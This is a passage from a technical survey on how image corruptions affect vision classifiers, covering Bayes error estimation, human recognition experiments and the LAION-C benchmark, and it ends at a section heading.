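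Inverting the colours of an image is reversible, but it can still make a trained network fail. In *Assessing Shape Bias Property of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018), a network trained on ordinary MNIST digits scored only 28.3% on their negatives. When the training data also included negatives of nine of the ten digits, the network scored 97.7% on negatives of the remaining digit, so it had learned from the other digits how to handle inversion. *On the Limitation of Convolutional Neural Networks in Recognizing Negative Images* (2017) found that networks trained only on negatives did poorly on ordinary images.

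Accuracy on inverted images can fall below chance. *Symmetry constrained machine learning* (2018) analyses a network in which inverting the colours reverses the ranking of the class scores. Whenever this network classifies an image correctly, it must misclassify its negative, so its accuracies on the originals and the negatives add up to at most 100%. If it scores 98% on ordinary digits, it can score at most 2% on their negatives, even though a person can read both.

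A fixed shuffle rearranges the pixels of every image in the same way. It is also reversible, but it hurts some networks even when they train on shuffled images. *Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data* (2019) compares two networks on MNIST. A convolutional network, which looks for patterns among neighbouring pixels, reached 99.5% accuracy on ordinary digits but learned more slowly and stayed less accurate on shuffled ones. A fully connected network, which is not designed to use which pixels are neighbours, performed almost identically on both.

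The damage also depends on how far the pixels move. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and multiplies the pixels of each patch by a table of learned weights. *Privacy-Preserving Image Classification Using Vision Transformer* (2022) uses this structure to classify encrypted images. If the encryption shuffles pixels only within patches, the network can learn the same weights in a different order. Shuffling pixels across the whole image does much more damage. In *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024), swapping 25,000 pairs of pixels, nearly all the pixels in the image, lowered a transformer's ImageNet accuracy by 25.2%. The swaps did not change the Bayes error, so the whole drop is excess error.

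These results hold only if every image is shuffled the same way. If each image gets its own random shuffle and nobody records it, only the number of pixels with each value is preserved. Similarly, a learner could subtract a fixed noise pattern added to every image, except where it pushed pixels out of range, but could not subtract fresh noise drawn for each image.

### Irreversible corruptions

A corruption is irreversible if it can turn different images into the same one. Occlusion does this by covering part of the picture. Clipping does it by setting every value above the maximum to the maximum, so a white shirt and a slightly darker wall can become one patch. Rounding merges values that are close together.

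Whether a corruption is reversible can depend on how the computer stores the result. Cutting the contrast to 1% is reversible in exact arithmetic, since multiplying by 100 restores the image. But an ordinary 8-bit image stores only whole-number grey levels from 0 to 255. After the cut, the full range spans only 2.55 levels, so rounding leaves three or four distinct greys. Stretching the contrast again makes these greys easier to tell apart but does not recover the lost levels.

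Blur can also remove information. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of three pixels reduces the contrast of stripes that repeat every four pixels by a factor of about 66,000. With exact arithmetic, a computer could restore that contrast. But in an 8-bit image, even stripes that went from black to white would now vary by only about 0.004 grey levels, and rounding removes them.

A corruption can remove information from an image without making its class harder to identify. Most handwritten digits, for example, stay legible in three or four shades of grey. Bayes error rises only when images from different classes become harder to distinguish. Suppose a mask over the left half of each digit makes every 3 look like an 8. The best classifier then has to guess on the 3s and 8s, which are a fifth of the images, and gets half of them wrong, which adds 10 percentage points to the Bayes error.

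### A worked example

An example with two equally likely classes shows how corruption strength affects the difference between a good learner and a bad one. Each image is a point in a plane. The clean images of one class all lie at $(-1, 0)$ and those of the other at $(1, 0)$. The corruption adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$ in every direction.

The best boundary is the vertical line halfway between the two points. Each point is 1 unit from the line, so an image ends up on the wrong side when the noise pushes it more than 1 unit towards the line. The probability of this is the Bayes error, $\Phi(-1/s)$, where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$.

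If a learner's boundary also passes through the midpoint but is turned by 60 degrees, its distance from each class is $\cos 60° = 0.5$. The noise is equally strong in every direction, so the learner's error is $\Phi(-0.5/s)$.

| Noise $s$ | Best classifier's error | Turned classifier's error | Gap in points | Test images needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | below 0.001% | 0.6% | 0.6 | 610 |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 13.6 | 30 |
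| 1 | 15.9% | 30.9% | 15.0 | 60 |
| 2 | 30.9% | 40.1% | 9.3 | 200 |
| 10 | 46.0% | 48.0% | 2.0 | 4,800 |

The boundary is equally wrong in every row, but the gap is large only at intermediate noise strengths, peaking at about 16 points near $s = 0.74$. Very weak noise causes a ceiling effect, because almost every image stays on the correct side of both lines. Under very strong noise, both classifiers approach the 50% error of guessing, which is a floor effect.

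The last column gives the approximate number of images at which the gap equals 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for statistical significance. It assumes that each classifier gets its own independent sample of $n$ images. With errors $p_1$ and $p_2$, the standard error of the gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}.$$

Detecting the difference takes about 60 images at $s = 1$ and about 4,800 at $s = 10$, or 80 times as many. With these sample sizes, a test would still miss the difference about half the time, because the measured gap is as likely to fall below the true gap as above it. Roughly doubling the number of images raises the chance of detection to 80%.

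Benchmarks usually test both classifiers on the same images. Because the classifiers share many of their mistakes, this reduces the number of images needed to detect the gap at $s = 10$ from 4,800 to about 3,200. Without this reduction, the 50,000 images in each altered copy of ImageNet-C would be enough to detect the gap up to about $s = 32$, where the Bayes error is 48.8%. A few hundred images would be enough only up to about $s = 2$.

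### Training data and denoising

A small training set can leave the learned boundary far from the optimal one. Turgeman and Tirer study the same two-class problem in $d$ dimensions. Their learner estimates the centre of each class from $N$ labelled examples and assigns each new image to the nearer centre. At $s = 1$, with $d = 1{,}000$ and $N = 100$, their formula gives an error rate of about 34%, compared with a Bayes error of 15.9%. Small errors in the estimated centres add up across the thousand coordinates and turn the boundary by about 66 degrees.

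Turgeman and Tirer also consider processing that reduces the data to fewer dimensions while keeping the full distance between the class centres. With 100 dimensions left, the formula gives an error of about 21%. The Bayes error is still 15.9%, because the discarded dimensions contained only noise. They prove that, for balanced training sets of any finite size, such processing lowers their approximation of the learner's error, and that a learner can find this processing from unlabelled data.

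Denoising can improve a benchmark score in this way without adding information. It can also make test images look more like a model's training images, a benefit that Turgeman and Tirer call trivial. In both cases, denoising reduces excess error.

Stronger corruption also requires more training data. In 1,000 dimensions, a model needs roughly 170 labelled examples per class at $s = 1$, and 17,000 at $s = 10$, to learn a boundary within about 60 degrees of the best one. If a model trained on heavily corrupted images scores near chance, the cause may be too few training examples.

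### Estimating Bayes error from images

In the worked example, the Bayes error follows from a known distribution. For real images nobody knows the distribution, so researchers have to estimate the Bayes error from samples.

Nearest-neighbour methods classify each labelled image by the labels of the images most similar to it. In a two-class problem with unlimited data and a single neighbour, if the nearest-neighbour error is $e$, the Bayes error is between $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \sqrt{1 - 2e})$ and $e$. For example, if $e$ is 18%, the Bayes error is between 10% and 18%. Density methods estimate how common each kind of image is within each class and then compute how much the classes overlap.

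*Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations* (Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi, 2025) tested such methods on artificial two-class data with known Bayes errors. The target was for 95% of the estimation errors to fall within a 5-point range. Nearest-neighbour methods did best overall, but to meet the target they needed 1,000 samples per class with two features, 2,000 with three and 2,500 with four. On the hardest data, with 12 features and 2,500 samples per class, the best method's range was nearly 15 points.

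A standard density method did far worse. On one type of data, its typical error grew from under 2 points with two features to about 29 points with ten, which is less accurate than always answering "25%".

*Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) estimates the label probabilities at each image by averaging the labels of other images, giving more weight to those within a distance of about $\sigma$. On a one-dimensional example, this method estimated the Bayes error as 14.26%, close to the true value of 14.27%. But the bound on the method's estimation error includes a term proportional to $1/\sqrt{n\sigma^d}$, where $n$ is the number of images and $d$ is the number of dimensions. Halving $\sigma$ without increasing this term requires $2^d$ times as many images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so it would require $2^{3072}$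 times as many.

Zhang and colleagues protect photographs from unwanted use in training by making small changes to them that raise the estimated Bayes error. The changes clearly disrupt training, and test accuracy was 69.68% when half of a CIFAR-10 training set was clean and half altered, compared with 91.16% for training on the clean half alone. Their proof guarantees that the estimate rises, but the true Bayes error may behave differently. The changes are meant to be imperceptible, and if people can still name the objects, the true Bayes error of the altered images must be low.

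One way to avoid the problem of dimensions is to reduce each image to a few features first. But this processing can also discard information, so the Bayes error of the features can be higher than that of the images. A high estimate may then reflect information that the features left out.

Theisen and colleagues instead fitted a normalising flow, an invertible network that turns simple Gaussian noise into realistic images. Because the network is invertible, the generated images have the same Bayes error as the Gaussian noise, which a computer can calculate accurately. This is a good estimate for real images only if the generated images follow the same distribution. The estimate for CIFAR-10 was 2.46%, but an existing classifier had reached an error of 0.3%. The estimate was above the best published error on six of the eleven datasets they examined. They had no direct way to check how close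 the generated distribution was to the real one, and memory limits kept them to images of 32 by 32 pixels.

The flows are more reliable as a source of artificial test data because the Bayes error of the generated images is known. On imitations of Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, a strong network's error was close to the Bayes error when the classes were well separated. The gap grew as Theisen and colleagues increased the noise they fed into the flow.

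### Estimating Bayes error from labels

The problem of dimensions disappears if the images come with soft labels, which give the probability of each class. With two classes, let $\eta_i$ be the probability that image $i$ belongs to class 1. The estimate is the average chance that the likelier class is wrong:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Err}}^* = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \min(\eta_i,\, 1 - \eta_i).$$

The formula does not use the pixels. With exact soft labels for 10,000 images, the estimate is within 0.7 percentage points of the Bayes error with 95% probability.

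Exact soft labels are not available, so researchers usually ask several annotators about each image and use the share who choose each class. This biases the estimate downwards. Suppose the two classes are equally likely for some image and two annotators label it independently. Half the time they agree and the image contributes zero, and half the time they disagree and it contributes 1/2. The average contribution is 1/4, when it should be 1/2.

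Ushio and colleagues showed in 2025 that this bias shrinks quickly when most images are clear. For a two-class version of CIFAR-10 with about 50 annotators per image, the bias is at most 0.28 points, whereas an earlier upper bound was 55.7 points. So a shortage of annotators cannot explain the overestimate for CIFAR-10, which arose because the annotators saw only shrunken photographs.

To correct such distortions, Ushio and colleagues keep only the order of the annotators' probabilities and refit the values to the original labels, one per image. The estimate converges to the true Bayes error if the order is right. Calibrated probabilities, meaning ones that match the actual class frequencies on average, can still give a wrong estimate. For example, if two equally common classes are perfectly distinguishable, a soft label of 0.5 for every image is calibrated, but the estimated Bayes error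 is 50% and the true one is zero.

Researchers can test an estimator on real data by flipping some of the labels at random. Flipping a share $\rho$ of the labels in a two-class task changes the Bayes error from $\mathrm{Err}^*$ to $\rho + (1 - 2\rho)\,\mathrm{Err}^*$, so a good estimate should change in the same way. In 2026, Ushio and colleagues extended this test to other measures of performance, including one that gives rare and common classes equal weight. The test works because the effect of flipping labels is known exactly, whereas there is no such formula for the effect of blurring photographs.

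### Disagreement between annotators

Disagreement among annotators also combines real ambiguity with carelessness. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) estimated the minimum error for classifying texts by emotion, using about three people's labels per text. With seven emotion classes, the estimates ranged from 25.8% to 39.1% depending on the statistical method, and correcting for annotators' mistakes lowered the bottom of the range to 19.7%. The same classifier could therefore look close to the limit or far from it. The paper concludes only that at least about a third of one classifier's errors were unavoidable. Images may be less ambiguous than emotions, but three labels per item are too few to estimate the limit reliably for either.

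More annotators would not solve the problem for corrupted images. In a corruption benchmark, the correct label comes from the image before the damage. The soft label in the formula is the probability of each class among all the original images that could have produced the damaged one. Annotators can only guess at these probabilities, and they may all agree on the wrong class, for example by calling a blurred wolf a dog.

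Human disagreement can also overstate the Bayes error. People shown digits with a fixed shuffle of the pixels would see only scattered dots and have to guess. Their disagreement would suggest a Bayes error near the error rate of guessing, even though the shuffle leaves the Bayes error unchanged. Refitting their answers would not help, because random guesses do not put the images in any useful order.

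## Human experiments: when people stop recognising corrupted images

The information bounds in the previous section are too loose to show when photographs become impossible to classify, and the Bayes error is hard to estimate from samples. A more direct approach is to show people corrupted images and record the corruption strength at which they fail to classify them. If people answer correctly, the task must be solvable, because a person's error, like a network's, is an upper bound on the Bayes error. It is much harder to draw conclusions from their failures.

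### Measuring a psychometric curve

A psychometric curve shows how accuracy depends on the strength of a signal. The experimenter shows observers many images at each of several corruption strengths and makes them pick an answer from a fixed list every time (a forced choice). Observers have to guess even when they see nothing, so cautious people don't score worse just because they are reluctant to answer. The curve is usually S-shaped, with accuracy staying high under weak corruption, dropping steeply in the middle and levelling off near chance once observers can only guess. Researchers often summarise it by the strength at which accuracy passes a fixed level, such as 50%.

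*Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (Geirhos, Janssen et al., 2017) tested four kinds of change to photographs. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme et al., 2018) extended this to twelve, with 82,880 trials in total. The twelve include noise, blur, lower contrast, rotation and three "eidolon" distortions, which scramble the picture locally.

Observers in a dark room sorted ImageNet photographs into 16 everyday classes such as dog, car and chair. In each trial a small square marked the centre of the screen for 300 milliseconds, the picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, and a noise pattern called a mask replaced it for another 200. The observer then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The short exposure and the mask limit feedback in the brain from later stages of visual processing to earlier ones. The experimenters wanted a fair comparison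 with the networks, which have no such feedback.

Each experiment had only three to six observers, all of them students, but each observer completed more than 1,100 trials. With eight corruption strengths, each observer completed 160 trials per strength, ten for each class. At a true accuracy of 50%, one observer's score has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so the curves are fairly precise for these particular observers.

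### Noise, contrast and blur

For the noise experiment, Geirhos and colleagues first turned the pictures grey and cut their contrast to 30%. They then added to each pixel a random number between $-w$ and $w$, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. The 2017 results compare people with three networks trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs:

| Noise width $w$ | People | VGG-16 | GoogLeNet | AlexNet |
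|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.5% | 89.9% | 81.7% | 70.0% |
| 0.1 | 75.1% | 44.0% | 34.0% | 19.3% |
| 0.35 | 45.6% | about chance | about chance | about chance |
| 0.6 | 16.8% | about chance | about chance | about chance |

People's accuracy fell to 50% at a noise width of roughly 0.3, and at 0.6 it was still clearly above the 6.25% expected by chance. The networks did badly even though they had already trained on the undamaged versions of the pictures, which came from ImageNet's training set.

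In the contrast experiment, people recognised more than 90% of the pictures at full contrast and did no better than chance at 1% contrast. The contrast at which they recognised half the pictures must lie between 30% and 1%, since they recognised most of the noiseless pictures in the table, which had 30% contrast. VGG-16 was more accurate than people on the faintest pictures, with 17.5% correct at 1% contrast.

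The blur experiment used Gaussian filters with standard deviations of up to 40 pixels on pictures 224 pixels wide. Geirhos and colleagues plot the human curve without stating its 50% point or where it reaches chance, but they report that people beat the networks by a wide margin. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) tested 90 observers and 52 models on 17 sets of altered images. The best models beat people on twelve, but people still did better on blur and on four other sets, including sketches and silhouettes.

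People also did well on eidolons, which they had almost certainly never seen before. At one intermediate strength they scored 75.3%, while the three networks in the 2017 study averaged 38.3%. A learner can therefore handle an unfamiliar distortion without labelled examples of it. However, as with the outlined digits of MNIST-C, people have far more visual experience than a network gets from its training images.

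### How people and networks spread their answers

When people could barely see the object, they still used all 16 answers about equally often. The networks settled on one or two. Geirhos and colleagues measured this with the entropy of the answers,

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{16} p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of answers naming class $i$. The maximum is 4 bits, for an even spread, and the minimum is zero, for a classifier that always gives the same answer. At a noise width of 0.35, AlexNet answered "bottle" for 92% of the images and GoogLeNet for 86%, while VGG-16 answered "dog" for 63%. The favourite class varied between networks and between corruptions, and it was not simply the most common class in the training data.

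AlexNet put 92% of the images at this noise level in one class, so its answers have an entropy of at most 0.7 bits and cannot contain more information than that about the correct class. People classified 45.6% of the images at this level correctly, so by Fano's inequality the images contain at least 0.8 bits about the correct class. AlexNet's answers must therefore have left out some of that information.

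A network normally answers with its highest-scoring class, which might exaggerate the collapse. In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues therefore let a ResNet-50 choose answers at random in proportion to its class probabilities. When they added enough randomness to match the spread of human answers at a noise width of 0.1, its accuracy fell below 10%, compared with 75% for people.

In the same data, people and networks also differ in the direction of their mistakes. Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026), in *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry*, looked for pairs of classes with more errors in one direction, such as cats being mistaken for dogs more often than dogs for cats. They found such an imbalance in 71% of class pairs for people and 54% for networks. The average imbalance in those pairs was 4 percentage points for people and 14 for networks. This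 difference in size is more informative than the difference in frequency, which counts even small imbalances that arise by chance when a pair has few errors. Fifteen newer architectures also had more lopsided errors than people overall.

### The changes that people tolerate

A noise width cannot be compared with a blur radius, and even a single setting affects pictures differently. Brightening a dark photograph may make the object easier to see, while brightening a pale one may wash it out. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, therefore gave every altered image $x'$ a visual-change score relative to its original $x$:

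$$\Delta_v(x,x') = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the change is invisible or improves the image,} \\ 1 - \mathrm{VIF}(x,x') & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Visual information fidelity (VIF) is an established measure of image quality. It uses statistical models of natural images and human vision to estimate how much information a viewer could extract from the altered image, as a fraction of what they could extract from the original. A second quality measure detects changes too faint to see. A score of 0 means no visible damage, and 1 means all the visual information is gone.

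Hu and colleagues recruited about 2,000 people online, showed them pictures for 200 milliseconds each, and asked whether each picture showed a car. For each of eight transformations, they collected five answers for each of 1,000 altered images and each original. They sorted the image pairs by how much the image had visibly changed, then looked for the point where accuracy fell significantly below that on the originals. They set a second limit where people's answers to the altered and original images agreed less often than they did for the least altered images.

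| Transformation | Limit for correct recognition | Limit for unchanged answers |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Shifted colour channels (RGB) | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

For frost, people recognised cars as well as in the originals up to a visual change of 0.84, and their answers stayed as consistent as could be expected up to 0.91. The answers could hold steady after accuracy had begun to fall because the two limits have different baselines. Nobody saw both versions of a picture, so the consistency limit compares the answers of different people.

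These limits mark where accuracy begins to drop on the psychometric curve, while the 50% points of Geirhos and colleagues lie further down the curve. The limits also depend on the size of the experiment. With more answers per image, Hu and colleagues could have detected smaller drops in accuracy, which would have lowered the limits.

Two corruptions with the same visual change score can differ in how hard they make an image to recognise. People tolerated a visual change of 0.98 from defocus blur but only 0.48 from colour jitter. VIF measures all the visible detail in a picture, and most of it is irrelevant to whether the picture shows a car. Blur can presumably remove nearly all of this detail and leave the outline of the car. The limits also depend on the pictures. On the tiny images of CIFAR-10, the frost limit for correct recognition was only 0.61.

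### The full range of visual change

In *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) applied nearly the same score to 14 corruptions and returned to the 16-class task. Their 7,718 online participants gave about 70,000 answers to corrupted images. Shen and colleagues drew corruption settings at random instead of fixing five severities, fitted a curve of accuracy against visual change, and averaged it over the whole range from 0 to 1.

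To check how much of this range ImageNet-C covers, they divided the range into 40 intervals and counted an interval as covered if it contained at least 20 images. ImageNet-C covers 59% of the range for brightness but only 33% for motion blur and for frosted-glass blur. Almost all of its Gaussian noise images have a visual change above 0.5, so they are of little use for testing how models handle mild noise.

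The missing part of the range affects how models rank. Two versions of the NoisyMix network had almost the same accuracy on ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise, but one was better over the full range. Two networks trained on stylised pictures swapped ranks. Shen and colleagues' own test sets also have gaps. For shot noise, they cover only 59% of the range, and the fitted curve fills in the rest.

The human lead was also larger over the full range. An ordinary ResNet-50 averaged 53% under median blur, 47% under frosted-glass blur and 43% under frost. Human averages, inferred from the paper's comparison scores, were about 84%, 82% and 81%. No network matched human accuracy over the whole range for any corruption, although the best three beat people in Gaussian noise when the visual change exceeded about 0.85.

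Shen and colleagues conclude that the gap between people and networks is larger than earlier studies found, but this conclusion depends partly on how they average accuracy. Human accuracy declines slowly until a turning point, near 0.8 for uniform noise, and then drops quickly. An average that weights the whole range equally therefore gives about four fifths of the weight to noisy images that people still recognise well. A test concentrated on the strongest noise would favour the best networks.

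### What human failure shows

If people reach chance at some corruption strength, that does not show the task is unsolvable there, because people in these experiments do not come close to the best possible classifier. They make avoidable mistakes even on undamaged pictures. In 2017, observers clicked "dog" for 11.7% of ordinary colour photographs of cats.

Part of the reason is surely the 200-millisecond exposure. Geirhos and colleagues expected that people with unlimited time and enough training would match the networks on undamaged pictures, and noted in 2021 that more time might also raise human accuracy on altered images. None of their experiments varied the exposure time, so we don't know how far the thresholds would move with longer exposure.

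Practice also matters, and observers had only about ten minutes before each experiment to learn to see through an unfamiliar distortion. The experiments also mixed all corruption strengths at random, and earlier research suggests that people do better when the strength stays the same throughout a block of trials. When three observers repeated the 2017 contrast experiment about six months later, their accuracy rose by 2.7 points on average. They saw the same pictures, but in a format without compression damage, so either the format or the extra practice could explain the gain.

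The number of classes can change a threshold even if the observer sees the same thing. Suppose a blur leaves visible only whether a picture shows an animal, a vehicle or some other object. The 16 classes include five animals, five vehicles and six other objects, so the best strategy is to guess within the right group, which gives an accuracy of 3/16, or 19%. Suppose instead that the observer only has to say whether the picture shows a car, and that cars make up half the pictures while the other 15 classes share the rest equally. Answering "car" for every vehicle is then correct 87% of the time. An experiment with two answers and one with 16 could therefore put the human limit at very different strengths of the same blur. The Bayes error also differs between the two tasks, so both thresholds depend on the task as well as the blur.

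At 1% contrast, the few shades of grey left in an 8-bit picture are too close together for the observers to use. VGG-16 still classified 17.5% of 1,120 such pictures correctly, about ten standard errors above chance. The network had trained on the undamaged versions of these pictures and might do worse on new ones, but its above-chance accuracy shows that the files still contained information that people could not see.

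Shen and colleagues found no significant difference between the human curves for Gaussian, uniform, shot and impulse noise, but at very high noise levels networks did better with uniform noise than with Gaussian noise. The kind of noise seems to affect what a network can extract even when it makes little difference to people. Geirhos and colleagues found that networks trained on a distortion beat people on it, and in *LAION-C* (2025), a newer benchmark, the best model far outperforms the best human observer on some distortions.

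### The case for human thresholds

Human thresholds are still useful because success is much more informative than failure. At a noise width of 0.35, all three networks in the 2017 study scored about chance, so their results alone couldn't show whether the task was solvable. People were 45.6% accurate, which puts the Bayes error at no more than about 54%, compared with 94% for guessing. The task is therefore solvable, and a benchmark designer can include that noise level without first finding a network that performs well at it.

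Hu and colleagues measure people for a different reason. They argue that a machine that takes over a task such as driving should at least cope with every change that does not affect human sight. This standard does not depend on the Bayes error, because a system that fails on frosted images that people recognise easily is a poor replacement for human sight, however well the best possible classifier could do. A system that meets the standard may still be far from the best possible.

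Hu and colleagues used their limits to test models. To pass, a model must be as accurate on images corrupted within the range that people tolerate as it is on the original images. None of 13 models passed with 95% confidence, though some shortfalls were tiny. In the worked example for Gaussian noise, a ResNet-50 lost 0.45 percentage points. The test is stricter for models than for people, because the human range extends until the data show a drop in accuracy, while a model passes only if the data show that there was no drop. A model whose accuracy did not change would fail about 95% of the time.

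In another respect, the standard may be too lenient. A driver can look at an object for longer than 200 milliseconds and watch it move, so the measured limits probably understate what drivers can see.

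## Training on the corruption: testing whether a task can be solved

When people fail to recognise a corrupted image, either the information is gone or they cannot use what is left. Training a network on the corruption is another way to check whether the information is still there. Researchers corrupt a large set of labelled images, train a model on them, and test it on new images with the same corruption. If this corruption-trained model scores well, the task is solvable, because the images must still contain enough information to recognise them, just as they must when people score well.

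As with the brightened digits of MNIST-C, the score also sets a minimum for the excess error of an ordinary model. If $h_0$ is the network before this training and $h_1$ is the network after it,

$$\mathrm{Err}(h_0) - \mathrm{Err}^* \geq \mathrm{Err}(h_0) - \mathrm{Err}(h_1).$$

This test is valid only if the network has to learn the classes to do well. If the training set contains other corrupted copies of the test pictures, the network can memorise the pictures instead. If the corruption depends on the label, the network can predict the label from the corruption itself.

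A bad score is much harder to interpret. The corruption may have removed the information, but the network may also have had too few images, too little training or an unsuitable design. Some models even discard the information before they can learn from it. *Time Blindness* (Upadhyay, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) uses videos in which every frame looks like random noise. A word is visible only because the dots inside its letters move one way and those around them move the opposite way. People identified the content of the videos with about 98% accuracy without training, while every video model in the study scored 0%. Such models typically sample frames and extract features from each one separately. A single frame contains almost no information about the word, so a model that processed frames one at a time would do little better than chance, however well it was trained.

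### Networks trained on noise

In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch on corrupted ImageNet photographs from the 16 classes in their human experiments. Each network learned from one kind of corruption, such as blur, rotation or noise, at strengths drawn at random from those in the test. The networks beat people by a large margin on the corruptions they had trained on.

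The results were clearest for the uniform noise used in the human experiments and for salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. At an intermediate strength, specialists scored above 70% on the noise they had trained on. Geirhos and colleagues also trained two networks, each on every kind of image in the experiment except one of these two noises. These networks did well on all eight kinds they had seen, but scored only 11 to 14% on the missing noise, where chance is 6.25%.

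The specialists' scores show that the Bayes error was below 30%, so the task could be solved. The other networks scored only 11 to 14%, which would look like a floor effect without the specialists for comparison, but at least 56 points of their error were excess. All the networks had the same design, so the others did worse mainly because they had not trained on the corruption.

A network trained only on salt-and-pepper noise scored about chance on uniform noise, and vice versa, although the two look much alike to people. People cope fairly well with uniform noise after only a few minutes of practice, so a better learner might have succeeded with the same training images. The network's failure therefore does not prove that those images were insufficient to identify the task.

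Under heavy noise, ordinary networks favoured one or two answers, while the specialists used all 16 about equally often, even at strengths where they were usually wrong. So the favouritism came from unfamiliarity with the noise and was not an unavoidable response to a weak signal. At the highest strengths the specialists' accuracy was also low, so the experiment doesn't show whether the task can be solved there. Some information must have been lost, since the strongest uniform noise clips 44% of the pixels.

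Even a good specialist may score well below what is possible. A network trained on uniform noise for 200 passes through the data did better than one trained for 100, so Geirhos and colleagues call a specialist's score a "lower bound on the achievable performance".

The strength of the corruption used in training also matters. *From Snow to Rain* (2026) compares classifiers trained on simulated snow at severity 2 with classifiers trained at severity 5. Those trained at severity 5 were 2 to 3 points more accurate on snow of that severity, while those trained at severity 2 did slightly better on mild snow. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026), the models tuned on the strongest blur and noise also did best on blurred and noisy images. The accuracy of a model trained only on mild corruption would therefore underestimate how much can still be learned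 from the most strongly corrupted images.

### What the labels add

A model trained on corrupted images could succeed because it has seen such images or because it has learned their labels. Corti, Becker and Saukh (2026) separated these two explanations in *No Frames, Just Frequencies*, while developing a system for smart glasses. They tested three small networks on 63 mixtures of up to four ImageNet-C corruptions applied in sequence, for example brightness, then noise, then reduced contrast.

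Training on labelled images with the right mixture gave the best results, and Corti and colleagues use it as their reference for what adaptation can achieve. They also trained the networks on the same corrupted data without labels, by rewarding confident answers. Only one of the three networks improved markedly. Training became unstable for the other two, so those networks, at least, needed the labels.

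Training on a corruption does not require anyone to label corrupted images. In the system Corti and colleagues propose, the glasses send only a short summary of how much fine and coarse detail each camera frame contains. A paired device, such as a phone, estimates the corruption from this summary, applies it to stored clean images that are already labelled, and trains on the result. This recovered 93 to 95% of the improvement from training on the true mixture.

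### The six distortions of LAION-C

*LAION-C* combines a new benchmark with measurements of human accuracy and a corruption-trained model. Its starting point is that large image collections from the web, such as LAION, already contain plenty of blurred, noisy and badly compressed pictures. A model trained on them may do well on ImageNet-C simply because it has seen those corruptions before. The designers therefore invented six distortions that should be rare online:

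| Distortion | Effect on the picture | Level 1 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | replaces square tiles with other pictures of similar colour | 4-pixel tiles | 28-pixel tiles |
| Vertical Lines | redraws the picture in short vertical strokes | 224 columns | 60 columns |
| Glitched | moves regions sideways and displaces the colour channels | 4 regions | 20 regions |
| Luminance Checkerboard | changes the brightness of the cells of a grid in a checkerboard pattern | by 50 grey levels | by 150 to 255 |
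| Geometric Shapes | covers the picture with squares, circles and stars | 150 shapes | 1,000 shapes |
| Stickers | pastes on small patches of other photographs | 100 patches | 1,200 patches |

On a standard measure of the distance between image collections, LAION-C is about 70 from LAION and ImageNet-C is about 40, which supports the choice.

The five levels run from near-perfect accuracy to chance. The designers set the strongest level so that either people or ViT-B, a medium-sized vision transformer, would do no better than guessing, and chose the others to give a gradual decline. This leaves room for future models to improve, but the strongest level may be so corrupted that no person or model could do better than guess.

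The test set has 273 photographs in each of 16 classes. Applying six distortions at five levels gives 131,040 images, enough to make a 3-point difference between two models statistically significant. The designers tested 58 models on these images, and 19 students completed 11,400 trials in a dark room. The students saw each picture for 2.5 seconds, far longer than the 200 milliseconds in the experiments of Geirhos and colleagues, and then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. They earned a bonus for accurate answers. The practice trials used other distortions so that nobody could learn the tested ones in advance.

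The next table gives accuracy averaged over the five levels. *LAION-C* lists scores by distortion for 18 models, none of which were trained on the distortions. The "best model" is the best of these 18.

| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% |
| Vertical Lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% |
| Glitched | 71.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 98.6% |
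| Geometric Shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% |
| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% |
| All six | 47.0% | 55.2% | 67.5% |

The best model overall is EVA-G, a very large vision transformer. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two general-purpose models from 2024, scored 54.1% and 50.2%, above the average person and below the best. A ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet scored 19.9%.

People and the best models score similarly on the first three distortions. Each participant saw only two of the six distortions, so the "best person" is not the same person throughout. Each of these scores comes from about 300 trials, which gives a standard error of up to 3 points, and picking the best of roughly six people favours those who got lucky. The half-point human lead on Glitched is therefore not evidence that people do better, and the lead on Mosaic could also be luck.

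Chance cannot explain the gaps of 18 to 41 points on the last three distortions. *LAION-C* suggests that models recognize covered objects well because some of them, including EVA-G, were trained to fill in hidden parts of images. This cannot be the whole explanation, because BEiT v2 was trained in a similar way, and its larger version scored 43.8% on Stickers but only 11.8% on Geometric Shapes.

### Fine-tuning on LAION-C

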